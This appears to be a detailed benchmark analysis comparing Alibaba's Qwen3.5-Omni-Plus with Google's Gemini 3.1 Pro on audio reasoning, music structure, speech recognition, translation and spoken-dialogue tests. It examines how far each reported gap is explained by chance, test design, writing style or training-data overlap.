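The fall takes about 7.2 seconds and the depth is roughly 260 metres, so the correct option is 200–300 metres. Mistaking the eight seconds for six gives about 150 metres, and ignoring the time the sound takes to return gives 314 metres, so either mistake leads to a wrong option.

Other questions need less mathematics but still take more than one step. In one, the model hears someone twang a metal ruler on the edge of a table several times and must say when the ruler stuck out furthest. The answer is the twang with the lowest pitch, because a longer piece vibrates more slowly. Another asks where someone is watching a sports match. The click of a remote control between two stretches of commentary suggests a television.

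The scoring software checks only the final answer, not any reasoning before it. Most questions have four options, but a few have two or three, so random guessing scores 29.3%.

Gemini's 3.7-point lead on MMAR is 37 questions, about three times the standard error of 1.2 points. Even if the two models' errors were unrelated, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the lead would still be more than twice that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* nevertheless calls Plus's MMAR result "comparable", while it describes Plus's 1.1-point lead on MMAU as "superior performance".

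An obvious explanation is that Gemini thinks before it answers and Plus does not. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-Cogito*, list scores that allow a rough check, again with the two versions of Qwen3-Omni:

| MMAR questions | Instruct | Thinking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 72.5 | 79.3 | +6.8 |
| Sounds only | 59.4 | 64.2 | +4.8 |
| Music only | 54.4 | 50.0 | −4.4 |
| All questions, including mixed recordings | 66.9 | 68.0 | +1.1 |

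Thinking improved Qwen3-Omni's scores on speech and sounds but lowered them on music, and the overall gain was much smaller than Gemini's lead over Plus. Gemini may benefit more from thinking than Qwen3-Omni did, since it is newer and probably much larger. But these scores suggest that thinking may not explain the whole gap.

The source of the recordings could also matter. MMAR uses newly collected audio, which models are less likely to have met in training, while MMAU draws on 13 existing audio collections and most of MMSU comes from public datasets. Plus may do better on recordings similar to those it trained on. But MMAR also differs from the other tests in its reasoning, so we can't tell from Alibaba's scores whether the reasoning or the recordings explain the results.

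Both models score well above the earlier systems that Li and colleagues list, the best of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro at 74.4%. Audio-Cogito, a version of Qwen3-Omni that Li and colleagues trained further on audio reasoning, reached 71.7%. Alibaba still trails Google on this kind of question but has improved a lot. Plus scored 80.0%, 13 points more than the Qwen3-Omni instruct model.

### Can a model answer without listening?

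The wording of a multiple-choice question can reveal the answer. *AUDITA* (Kabir, Kurdydyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Is someone laughing?", from older audio datasets. Models can often answer such questions correctly without the recording, presumably because people tend to ask about sounds that are there.

Researchers check whether questions can be answered without the audio by giving them to a text-only language model or by replacing the recordings with noise. If the model still does better than random guessing, the text must contain clues to the answers.

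When Sakshi and colleagues replaced MMAU's recordings with noise, two older models, MuLLaMa and SALMONN, scored almost the same as before. Both had scored only a little over 30% with the real recordings, compared with about 26% for random guessing, so they had apparently made little use of the audio. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell sharply, which suggests that it had relied on the recordings. In a similar experiment on MMAR, Qwen2.5-Omni still scored slightly above random guessing when given noise, even though Ma and colleagues had told question writers and reviewers to rule out questions that could be answered from the text alone.

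The evidence that MMSU tests listening is weaker. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models were using the audio because scores fell only slightly when they added noise to the recordings without removing the speech. But a model that ignored the recordings wouldn't have lost many points either, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models understood the speech or guessed well.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Plus both score at least 80% on all three tests. That would be very hard from the text alone, so both are almost certainly using the recordings. Clues in the text probably raise both models' scores by similar amounts, so they affect the gap between the models less than the scores themselves.

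The problem was especially clear in MuChoMusic, a music test whose questions were generated from people's written descriptions of music and then checked by hand (*MuChoMusic*, 2024). Zang, O'Brien and colleagues gave the questions to 11 text-only models in *Are you really listening?* (2025). Eight scored more than 50%, and the best reached 56.4%, compared with 25% for random guessing. OpenMU, an audio model built on the text-only Llama 3 8B, scored lower than Llama 3 8B itself.

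One question is which genre best describes a piece, with the options "acoustic folk", "techno", "features acoustic guitars" and "indie folk". Ten of the 11 text-only models correctly chose indie folk. A model can rule out "features acoustic guitars" because it isn't a genre, but the option also suggests that the piece is some kind of folk. MuChoMusic included options like this, which are true of the recording but don't answer the question, to show what kinds of mistakes models make. Models can also use general knowledge, for instance to guess that a 1980s pop song has a synthesiser.

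Zang and colleagues kept the recordings, questions and correct answers but replaced the wrong options. The result is RUL-MuchoMusic, the version that Alibaba used. They created it in three steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, wrote many plausible wrong answers to each question.
2. A smaller text-only model, Qwen 2.5 7B, estimated how likely it was to choose each option without hearing the music.
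3. The researchers kept the four wrong answers that tempted the small model most.

To measure how much a question depends on hearing, they calculated a "perceptual index":

PI = probability of choosing a wrong option / probability of choosing any of the options

An index close to 1 means that a text-only model will almost certainly get the question wrong. The average index rose from 0.43 in the original test to 0.86 in the new one. Each question has four versions, each leaving out a different one of the four wrong answers, so that a score depends less on which options are shown.

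With the new answer options, text-only models fell to roughly the level of random guessing, and so did audio models given noise instead of music. A high score on RUL-MuchoMusic is therefore better evidence that a model uses the audio than a high score on the other multiple-choice tests.

Plus leads by 12.8 points, or about 150 questions, which is roughly nine times the lead's standard error. Thinking may have lowered Gemini's score here, as it lowered Qwen3-Omni's by 3.7 points, but Plus would still lead by about nine points after allowing for a similar loss. The wrong answer options may even have put Plus at a disadvantage, because they were ones an earlier Qwen model tended to choose.

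Many of the questions are still poor. Two have "Not specified in the description" as the correct answer, although the model never sees a description. Another asks who the primary vocalist is, and the correct answer is "Male". Zang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet check all 1,187 questions against written descriptions of the music. It flagged 201 questions (17%), some wrongly.

These flaws could favour a model trained on similar descriptions, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. They could do so only if Plus's accuracy on the flagged questions were about 76 percentage points higher than Gemini's. A test with better questions would still be a useful check. *PianoBench* (2026) describes one candidate, HumMusQA, in which experts write the questions and wrong answers, then try to answer without listening so they can remove weak options.

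### Dividing songs into sections: SongFormBench

SongFormBench tests whether a model can identify the structure of a whole song. It has 200 songs from the existing HarmonixSet collection and 100 Chinese songs. A team led from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an had experts revise the annotations for all 300 (Hao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *SongFormer*).

The model has to list when each section starts and give each section one of eight labels: intro, verse, pre-chorus, chorus, bridge, instrumental, silence or outro. An answer might begin with an intro at 0 seconds, a verse at 14.2 seconds and a chorus at 41.8 seconds.

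Each set of songs has three scores. Label accuracy is the share of a song's running time that the model labels correctly. The other two measure how well the model places the boundaries between sections. A boundary counts as correct if it is within 0.5 seconds of a true one on the strict score, or within three seconds on the loose score.

Both boundary scores are F-measures, which combine precision (P), the share of the model's boundaries that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the true boundaries that the model found:

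F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a song has ten boundaries and a model marks eight, six of them within half a second of a true one. Its precision is 6/8, its recall is 6/10 and its strict score is about 67%. If all eight are within three seconds, its loose score is about 89%. A model can't do well by marking a boundary every few seconds, because most of those marks would be wrong, lowering its precision.

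Hao and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and their own specialised system, SongFormer, so it is possible to put four systems side by side:

| Score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | SongFormer | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmonixSet, labels | 74.8 | 80.7 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| HarmonixSet, boundaries within 0.5 s | 42.3 | 69.6 | 46.8 | 72.9 |
| HarmonixSet, boundaries within 3 s | 81.3 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 85.3 |
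| Chinese songs, labels | 80.6 | 89.1 | 78.1 | 87.1 |
| Chinese songs, boundaries within 0.5 s | 41.2 | 68.8 | 43.2 | 65.7 |
| Chinese songs, boundaries within 3 s | 83.3 | 85.1 | 71.9 | 84.2 |

The two studies are only roughly comparable, because Alibaba used all eight labels, while Hao and colleagues merged pre-chorus with verse to compare SongFormer with older systems. Merging the two labels makes the task slightly easier for SongFormer and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

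Gemini 3.1 Pro's main weakness is timing. On the HarmonixSet songs, its boundary score is 31 points higher with the loose limit than with the strict one, while the difference for Plus is 12 points. Gemini often detects that a new section has begun but places the change a second or two off. Hao and colleagues saw the same problem in Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose boundaries could be up to two seconds off. They used its labels for 4,387 of SongFormer's training songs but ignored its timings.

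Plus may be more precise because the Qwen team inserted written timestamps at random intervals into the training audio. Another possible reason is that Plus was trained on similar data. Hao and colleagues released a training set of more than 14,000 annotated songs alongside the benchmark, and Alibaba hasn't said whether it used them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro might also have done better under other conditions. It scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on three of the six measures, and by 11 points on loose boundaries in Chinese songs. A newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at the task, so Alibaba's prompt, output format or choice of labels may have lowered its scores. Even so, Plus scored higher than both Gemini models on all six measures.

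SongFormer is harder to beat. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus outscored it on all three HarmonixSet measures, which is impressive for a general-purpose model, but SongFormer led on all three for the Chinese songs, by 0.9 to 3.1 points. The merged labels could explain its two-point lead in labelling. Its lead in placing boundaries is also small and, with only 100 songs, could be due to chance.

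## Which model transcribes and translates speech more accurately?

Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus made fewer transcription errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro on every speech recognition benchmark that Alibaba used. It made about 10% fewer errors across 60 languages and 85% fewer on Chinese dialects. The two models are nearly level in translation. Alibaba's recognition scores probably overstate Qwen's lead in English, where Gemini did slightly better in an outside test.

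### The recordings

Alibaba used seven sets of recordings, four of them entirely Chinese:

| Test set | Language | Recordings | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS | 60 of its 102 languages | Native speakers reading sentences from Wikipedia and related sites | 350 test sentences per language |
| Common Voice 15 | English, Mandarin, Cantonese and Taiwanese Mandarin | Volunteers reading short sentences into their own devices | 16,000 clips in the English test |
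| LibriSpeech | English | Audiobooks, split into "clean" and harder "other" recordings | 5 hours in each half of the test |
| WenetSpeech | Mandarin | Internet audio and meetings | 23 and 15 test hours |
| KeSpeech | Standard Mandarin and eight of its regional dialects | Speakers from 34 Chinese cities | 1,500 hours, mostly for training |
| MIR-1K | Chinese pop songs | Amateur singers | 1,000 clips, or just over 2 hours |
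| Opencpop | Mandarin pop songs | One professional singer | 100 songs, mostly for training |

Most of this audio is read or sung, so it has few of the hesitations and interruptions of ordinary conversation. WenetSpeech comes closest to everyday speech. Researchers built the two singing sets for purposes other than transcription: MIR-1K to separate voices from accompaniment, and Opencpop to train software that synthesizes singing.

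### Recognition scores

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* has these error rates, in per cent:

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flash | Plus | Plus's errors compared with Gemini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, 60 languages | 7.32 | 10.75 | 6.55 | −11% |
| Common Voice, English | 8.73 | 5.90 | 4.83 | −45% |
| Common Voice, Mandarin | 8.59 | 4.25 | 3.46 | −60% |
| Common Voice, Taiwanese Mandarin | 6.78 | 2.68 | 2.27 | −67% |
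| Common Voice, Cantonese | 13.40 | 3.45 | 1.95 | −85% |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 3.36 | 1.30 | 1.11 | −67% |
| LibriSpeech, other | 4.41 | 2.43 | 2.23 | −49% |
| WenetSpeech, internet | 11.53 | 4.41 | 4.30 | −63% |
| WenetSpeech, meetings | 14.21 | 5.51 | 5.84 | −59% |
| KeSpeech | 23.67 | 4.47 | 3.46 | −85% |
| MIR-1K | 8.76 | 4.94 | 4.56 | −48% |
| Opencpop | 6.83 | 1.11 | 1.49 | −78% |

Most of these gaps are far too large to be due to chance. For example, the clean half of LibriSpeech has roughly 50,000 words, so Gemini made about 1,700 errors there and Plus about 550.

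FLEURS is the exception because Plus's lead is small and a few languages account for much of it. Plus did far better in Tajik (10.0% against 20.4%), Asturian (15.8% against 23.7%) and Bengali (16.2% against 21.9%). Without those three, its average lead would shrink from 0.77 points to about 0.4. Gemini was well ahead in Hindi (4.5% against 9.7%), Persian (8.9% against 12.0%) and Latvian (3.7% against 6.7%).

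Flash loses to Gemini on FLEURS by more than three points but beats it on every other test in the table. Flash is weak in less common languages such as Tajik, where its error rate was 41.1%. On the Mandarin and Cantonese tests, it is nearly as accurate as Plus.

The results depend on the recordings as much as on the language. In English, Gemini has a lower error rate than Plus on FLEURS (2.7% against 3.2%) but a much higher one on LibriSpeech and Common Voice. In Mandarin, Plus makes about 20% fewer errors than Gemini on FLEURS and about 60% fewer on Common Voice and WenetSpeech. A real difference in how well the models recognise a language should be more consistent across test sets.

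### Why is the gap so wide in Chinese?

The obvious explanation is training data. Chinese made up about 14 million (35%) of the 40 million hours of speech used to train the audio encoder. English made up another 35%, and more than 20 other languages made up the rest.

The amount of Chinese training data can't fully explain the result, because the encoder was trained on just as much English and Plus still lost to Gemini on FLEURS English. The content of the Chinese recordings probably matters more. Qwen3-ASR, which produced the transcripts for this training, handles 22 Chinese dialects, so Plus could have learned from those transcripts how dialect speech maps onto written Chinese.

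KeSpeech results for other systems support this. Shi, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report*, tested several of them:

| System | Developer | KeSpeech error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | OpenAI | 28.79% |
| GPT-4o-Transcribe | OpenAI | 26.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 24.71% |
| Doubao-ASR | ByteDance | 5.27% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Alibaba | 5.10% |

The American systems all have error rates of around 25% or more, while the two Chinese ones are close to 5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Plus fit the same pattern. The most likely reason is that Chinese companies have much more dialect speech to train on. Chatbots tend to tidy up sentences, but that can't explain the results for Whisper and GPT-4o-Transcribe, which are dedicated recognisers. The explanation also can't be specific to Alibaba's models, because ByteDance's system does just as well.

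Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer dedicated recogniser, classifies KeSpeech as translation from dialect into Mandarin. A system that accurately transcribes a regional word can therefore lose points because the reference transcript uses the standard one. Alibaba's models may have an advantage simply because they are better at matching the reference wording.

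For Cantonese, the translation scores (in BLEU) help to separate understanding from writing:

| Translation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Plus | Plus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese speech into English text | 27.7 | 30.3 | +2.6 |
| Cantonese speech into Chinese text | 21.2 | 36.8 | +15.6 |
| Chinese speech into Cantonese text | 23.7 | 36.7 | +13.0 |
| English speech into Cantonese text | 25.5 | 40.1 | +14.6 |

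Much of Gemini's Cantonese gap seems to come from how it writes Cantonese rather than how well it understands the speech. It trails Plus by 14.6 points when translating English into Cantonese, which involves no Cantonese audio, but by only 2.6 points when translating spoken Cantonese into English. Written Cantonese can follow everyday speech or the more formal standard shared with Mandarin, and a model that picks the wrong one scores badly even if its meaning is right. The same problem could account for part of Plus's 85% lead on Common Voice Cantonese.

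Training on similar recordings is harder to rule out. LibriSpeech, Common Voice, WenetSpeech and KeSpeech have large training sets, while FLEURS has only about ten hours per language. Plus's lead is smallest on FLEURS, as we would expect if Plus had trained on the larger sets.

Plus also improved on its own teacher, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, by a suspiciously large amount on Common Voice Cantonese, cutting the error rate by 74% from 7.57%. On FLEURS Cantonese, it cut the rate by only 45%, from 3.98% to 2.2%. Training on Common Voice recordings would explain the difference, but so might other changes, such as Plus's much larger size.

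### How much of the gap is writing style?

LibriSpeech allows a rough check for English, since models should make more errors on its harder "other" half than on its clean half. Plus makes twice as many, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rate rises by only about a third, from 3.36% to 4.41%. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro shows a similarly small rise, from 2.89% to 3.56%, while the error rates of all six other systems in the comparison by Shi and colleagues at least double.

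A steady number of errors unrelated to the sound would produce this pattern. Suppose Gemini loses c percentage points on both halves because of spelling and formatting, and its real mistakes double as Plus's do:

4.41 − c = 2 × (3.36 − c)

This gives c = 2.31. Gemini's real error rates would then be 1.05% and 2.10%, almost the same as Plus's 1.11% and 2.23%, so writing style could plausibly explain the whole LibriSpeech gap. But the assumptions are guesses, and Gemini might have another fault that affects both halves equally, such as occasionally leaving out a sentence. Reading Gemini's transcripts would show whether the gap comes from writing style or real errors.

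Tidying up speech can raise the measured error rate just as much. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, which announced a dedicated recogniser, gives the example of someone who says "let's meet Tuesday—no, Wednesday". Shortening this to "let's meet Wednesday" leaves out two of the five words, which is a 40% error rate against a literal transcript. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (Bian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an Alibaba recogniser that lets users choose between a literal and a polished transcript.

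Later Alibaba tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that the setup matters a great deal. Bian and colleagues ran it on nine FLEURS languages: Indonesian, Japanese, Thai, Filipino, Vietnamese, Korean, Malay, Spanish and Portuguese. The same languages appear in the Qwen3.5-Omni results, so it is possible to compare the averages:

| System | Error rate in the Qwen3.5-Omni tests | Error rate in Alibaba's later tests |
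|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.33% | 4.59% |
| GPT-4o-Transcribe | 3.67% | 3.95% |
| Plus | 2.44% | Not tested |

Gemini's error rate was more than a point higher in the later tests, and this increase was larger than its original gap to Plus. Gemini beat GPT-4o-Transcribe in the first tests but lost to it in the later ones. Different scoring can't easily explain this, because GPT-4o-Transcribe's results hardly changed except in Korean, where both systems' error rates roughly doubled. A different prompt, different settings or an update to Gemini is more likely.

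Gemini scored worse on these languages in the later tests than in Alibaba's. This also counts against the suspicion that the Qwen team chose an unusually bad setup for Gemini, in which case we would expect its later scores to be better.

### An outside test in English

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a transcription test on English recordings. Half the score comes from AgentTalk, a set of recordings of speech directed at voice assistants. The rest comes from parliamentary debates and company earnings calls, with corrected transcripts. Artificial Analysis (2026) keeps the AgentTalk recordings private, so developers can't have trained on them.

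Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2.8% with high thinking and 3.6% with low thinking in November 2026. Plus was not on that list, but an August version in Chinese, Artificial Analysis' *语音转文本 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, listed it at 3.5%. The company made small changes to the test between the two versions, but they probably had little effect, since Flash scored 13.5% both times.

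With high thinking, Gemini therefore made about a fifth fewer errors than Plus, and it made about as many with low thinking. On LibriSpeech, by contrast, Gemini made two to three times as many errors as Plus. The outside result deserves more weight for English because half of it rests on unseen recordings and the tester had no model of its own to promote. It doesn't cover Chinese, where Plus has its biggest leads.

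More thinking made Gemini more accurate on these recordings, although thinking made Qwen3-Omni worse at transcription. This suggests that thinking didn't hold Gemini back in Alibaba's tests. With high thinking, Gemini transcribed about nine seconds of audio per second and cost $18.15 per 1,000 minutes, compared with 49 seconds and $7.72 with low thinking.

Flash's 13.5% error rate is surprisingly high given its 1.30% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, and long recordings may be the reason. Earnings calls, which often last about an hour, make up a quarter of the score. If Flash matched Plus's 3.5% on everything else, an error rate of about 44% on the calls would produce the 13.5% total. A model that skips long passages could easily reach that rate.

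### Dedicated recognisers

Plus does well against Alibaba's own dedicated systems on the public tests. These are their error rates, in per cent:

| Test | Plus | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (January) | Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR (September) | Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, English | 3.2 | 3.35 | 4.17 | 4.72 |
| FLEURS, Mandarin | 2.9 | 2.41 | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| LibriSpeech, clean | 1.11 | 1.63 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
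| LibriSpeech, other | 2.23 | 3.38 | 2.24 | 2.19 |
| WenetSpeech, internet | 4.30 | 4.97 | 4.31 | 4.37 |
| Common Voice, English | 4.83 | 7.39 | – | – |
| KeSpeech | 3.46 | 5.10 | – | – |
| MIR-1K | 4.56 | 6.25 | – | – |
| Opencpop | 1.49 | 3.08 | – | – |

Plus beats Qwen3-ASR-1.7B on every test here except FLEURS Mandarin, but Qwen3-ASR-1.7B is a small model that anyone can download. Plus's results against the two newer recognisers are mixed and mostly very close.

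Small differences between these columns mean little, because the teams scored their tests differently. GPT-4o-Transcribe's error rate on FLEURS English was 2.40% in the Qwen3-ASR tests, 3.2% in the Qwen3.5-Omni tests and 5.79% in the tests of the two newer recognisers. The newer WenetSpeech scores are also based on corrected reference transcripts, since some of the originals didn't match the audio. Shi and colleagues think recognisers already score as well as such transcript errors allow on several public tests.

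Specialised systems look much stronger on Artificial Analysis's recordings:

| System | Developer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | Alibaba | 1.7% |
| Scribe v3 | ElevenLabs | 1.9% |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | Microsoft | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Google | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | Google | 2.8% |
| Plus | Alibaba | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-Transcribe | OpenAI | 4.0% |

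Neither general-purpose model is the obvious choice for plain English transcription. The best dedicated recogniser, also from Alibaba, makes about half as many errors as Plus. MAI-Transcribe-2 costs $1.67 per 1,000 minutes, less than a tenth of the price of Gemini with high thinking. An older Alibaba recogniser, Qwen3 ASR Flash, did worse than both general-purpose models, with an error rate of 5.9%, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*. Artificial Analysis had to cut long recordings into pieces of about 30 seconds for it, which may have removed useful context.

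How Gemini compares with other models again depends heavily on the test. In the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report*, it made about twice as many errors as MAI-Transcribe-2 on eight Common Voice languages (9.43% against 4.77%). The two were almost level across seven Asian languages on GigaSpeechBench, a 2026 collection of real-world speech (27.69% against 26.52%). Common Voice seems to be an especially bad test for Gemini, so its poor results there shouldn't count for too much. Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR had a much lower error rate than either model on GigaSpeechBench, at 15.09%, so Alibaba's strength in Asian languages isn't confined to old test sets. No Qwen3.5-Omni result is available for that comparison.

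### Translation

Plus's lead in translation is much smaller. The appendix to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* confirms that the scores are BLEU:

| FLEURS translation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flash | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| To and from Chinese | 29.5 | 26.9 | 30.2 |
| To and from English | 34.6 | 32.0 | 35.4 |
| All together | 32.1 | 29.4 | 32.8 |

Plus's lead of 0.7 points is about 2% of the score. If Gemini's translation shared 50 short word sequences with the reference, Plus's would share roughly 51. Few readers would notice the difference, and the extra match might only mean that Plus chose the same synonym as the human translator. Flash's deficit of 2.7 points is more meaningful, though still modest.

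The average hides a difference between directions:

| Direction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flash | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of English | 31.8 | 30.4 | 33.8 |
| Out of Chinese | 19.6 | 18.1 | 21.4 |
| Into English | 37.4 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| Into Chinese | 39.4 | 35.7 | 38.9 |

Cantonese affects these averages more than any other language. It contributes about a third of Plus's net lead in translation to and from Chinese, and much of that seems to come from how Gemini writes. Without Cantonese, Gemini's lead in translation into Chinese would grow from 0.5 points to about 0.8.

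Gemini's biggest wins come from Indian and African languages. They don't seem to be due to better hearing, because Plus transcribes the same languages slightly more accurately:

| Language | Transcription errors: Gemini | Transcription errors: Plus | BLEU into English: Gemini | BLEU into English: Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 14.8% | 13.9% | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| Kannada | 16.3% | 16.0% | 33.1 | 26.4 |
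| Punjabi | 14.4% | 13.7% | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| Swahili | 9.9% | 9.4% | 42.6 | 35.0 |

Plus apparently recognises the words but interprets their meaning less accurately. Gemini also scores higher on translation from all four languages into Chinese, so the problem isn't specific to English. Unlike the 0.7-point average gap, these gaps of five to eight points are large enough to matter to someone who relies on the translations. Plus scores higher for all four languages in the other direction, so the better model for a Swahili speaker depends on whether they are speaking or reading.

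## How do they compare in spoken conversation and speech output?

In Alibaba's tests, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro are about equally good at answering spoken questions. Plus clearly leads on only one of four benchmarks, VoiceBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't produce speech, so Alibaba compared Plus's voice with those of other systems, including an older Google speech model that made about as many errors as Plus.

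| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flash | Plus | Plus's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBench | 88.9 | 87.8 | 93.1 | +4.2 |
| URO-Bench-pro, understanding | 69.1 | 64.1 | 66.3 | −2.8 |
| URO-Bench-pro, reasoning | 84.0 | 83.8 | 86.3 | +2.3 |
| URO-Bench-pro, oral conversation | 99.2 | 98.7 | 99.8 | +0.6 |
| SpeechRole | 124.2 | 119.8 | 123.5 | −0.7 |
| WildSpeech-Bench | 76.3 | 72.2 | 75.4 | −0.9 |

Plus and Gemini each lead on three of the six scores, and Flash trails Gemini on all six. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* says Plus beats Gemini on VoiceBench but "matches" it on the others it discusses. The general claim to surpass Gemini in dialogue therefore rests mainly on VoiceBench.

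### VoiceBench

VoiceBench plays a spoken question or request to a model and grades the text of its answer. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceBench*, describe eight parts with 6,783 recordings:

| Part | Recordings | Speech | Task | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 636 | Synthetic | Open-ended requests | Judge model, 1 to 5 |
| CommonEval | 200 | Real | Open-ended questions | Judge model, 1 to 5 |
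| SD-QA | 553 | Real | Factual questions | Comparison with a reference answer |
| MMSU | 3,074 | Synthetic | Exam questions with four options | Accuracy |
| OBQA | 455 | Synthetic | Multiple-choice questions | Accuracy |
| BBH | 1,000 | Real | Short reasoning puzzles | Accuracy |
| IFEval | 345 | Synthetic | Instructions about the form of the answer | Fixed rules |
| AdvBench | 520 | Synthetic | Harmful requests | Share refused |

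The MMSU in this table comes from a written exam and is unrelated to the speech test of the same name. The overall score is the unweighted average of the parts, so the 200 CommonEval questions count as much as the 3,074 in MMSU. Alibaba's version probably has a ninth part, WildVoice, which the company also used for Qwen3-Omni.

About three quarters of the recordings are synthetic speech from Google's text-to-speech service. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this by making a synthetic version of CommonEval, whose original questions come from volunteers speaking into their own devices. All six systems they compared scored higher on the synthetic version, five of them by at most 0.21 points on the five-point scale and VITA by 1.06. The ranking of the systems stayed much the same. Synthetic speech therefore probably raises the scores of both Plus and Gemini without changing which one is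 ahead, unless one of them does unusually badly on real recordings.

VoiceBench also tests knowledge and reasoning more than hearing. Chen and colleagues tested a pipeline in which OpenAI's Whisper transcribed each question and GPT-4o answered the transcript. It scored 87.2, slightly more than the 86.1 of GPT-4o-Audio, which processed the recordings directly. GPT-4o scored 89.8 when given the original questions as text. Whisper's transcripts don't convey a speaker's tone, so tone evidently matters little to the score.

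Those results make Gemini's 88.9 look surprisingly low. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a much stronger model than GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, yet it scored no higher than GPT-4o did when GPT-4o was given the questions in writing. VoiceBench may be too easy to distinguish well between strong models, since both Plus and Gemini scored close to the maximum of 100, but Plus's 93.1 shows that a higher score than Gemini's was possible.

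Another possibility is that Gemini lost points for the form of its answers. The AdvBench scorer checks for set phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a refusal worded differently gets no credit. On the multiple-choice parts, software has to extract a letter from the reply. The overall score averages nine parts, so a 4.2-point lead is equivalent to a 38-point lead on a single part, and one part where Gemini's answers didn't fit the expected format could account for much of it. The Qwen team published only the overall scores, so this can't be checked.

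Chance is a much less likely explanation for Plus's lead. If a model is right 90% of the time on every part, the standard error of its overall score is about half a point, and Plus's lead is roughly eight times that. Thinking probably didn't lower Gemini's score either, since it helped Qwen3-Omni on VoiceBench. Plus most likely answers this kind of question better under Alibaba's conditions, though the size of its lead may depend on the scoring.

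Many of the questions are also unlike anything people would say to a voice assistant. *WildSpeech-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a detailed film review all in lower case, which would make no difference to a spoken answer.

### The other three conversation tests

*URO-Bench* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test understanding, reasoning and oral conversation in systems that both listen and speak. It includes questions that depend on how someone speaks and conversations with several turns, and its harder "pro" track has 20 sets of questions. Normally, a speech recogniser transcribes the spoken answer, GPT-4o mini grades the transcript, and separate software rates the sound quality (*CoSTA*, 2026). Alibaba lists its *URO-Bench* results under text output, so sound quality did not affect the scores.

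Gemini and Plus both average 84.1 across the three URO-Bench-pro scores. Gemini scores higher on understanding and Plus on reasoning, even though Gemini's main strength in audio understanding was multi-step reasoning. Ziyang Ma, a core contributor to Qwen3.5-Omni, also co-wrote *URO-Bench*, but the tied average gives no sign that this helped Plus.

The oral conversation scores, 99.2 and 99.8, are too close to the maximum to distinguish the models. They also cover only three tasks, which the Qwen team may have chosen because they can be graded from text. In *From Text to Talk* (2025), which used the official procedure with spoken answers, the best of several older models scored only 61.3 on oral conversation in the pro track. Newer models are much better, but some of the difference probably comes from the Qwen team's narrower test.

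*SpeechRole* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model stays in character. It has 392 test dialogues in English and Chinese, based on 98 characters from films, television, animation and games. Half of the dialogues have a single exchange and half have several. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores each reply from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, such as following instructions, sounding natural, showing suitable emotion and keeping to the character's personality.

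A SpeechRole score can exceed 100 because it compares the model's marks with those of reference replies. The references have text by GPT-4.1 and voices from three speech synthesis systems. For each reply, the score is

100 × average of (mark for the model / mark for the reference)

If the judge gives the model a 9 and the three references 7, 8 and 7, the ratios are 1.29, 1.13 and 1.29, and the score is about 123. Plus and Gemini both scored close to this, so the judge typically rated their replies more than 20% above the references. Gemini's 0.7-point lead over Plus is negligible by comparison.

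Half of the eight criteria assess the voice, but Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't produce speech. Alibaba must have either dropped those criteria or had another system read Gemini's replies aloud, but its notes on the results mention neither. This change could also explain why the scores are so high. In the original English results, GPT-4o Audio scored the equivalent of 92 and the best system scored 96. If Alibaba kept the same judge, an older Google model, Gemini may also have benefited slightly, because the judge might give higher scores to a familiar style.

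*WildSpeech-Bench* comes closest to what people ask assistants in practice. Zhang and colleagues selected 1,000 questions from real conversations with ChatGPT and turned them into speech in voices of different ages. They added 100 recordings by two native English speakers in which pauses, stress, tone, stuttering or similar-sounding words affect how to interpret the sentence. In one pair, the position of a pause determines whether a musician is performing on stage for the fans or performing for fans who are on stage.

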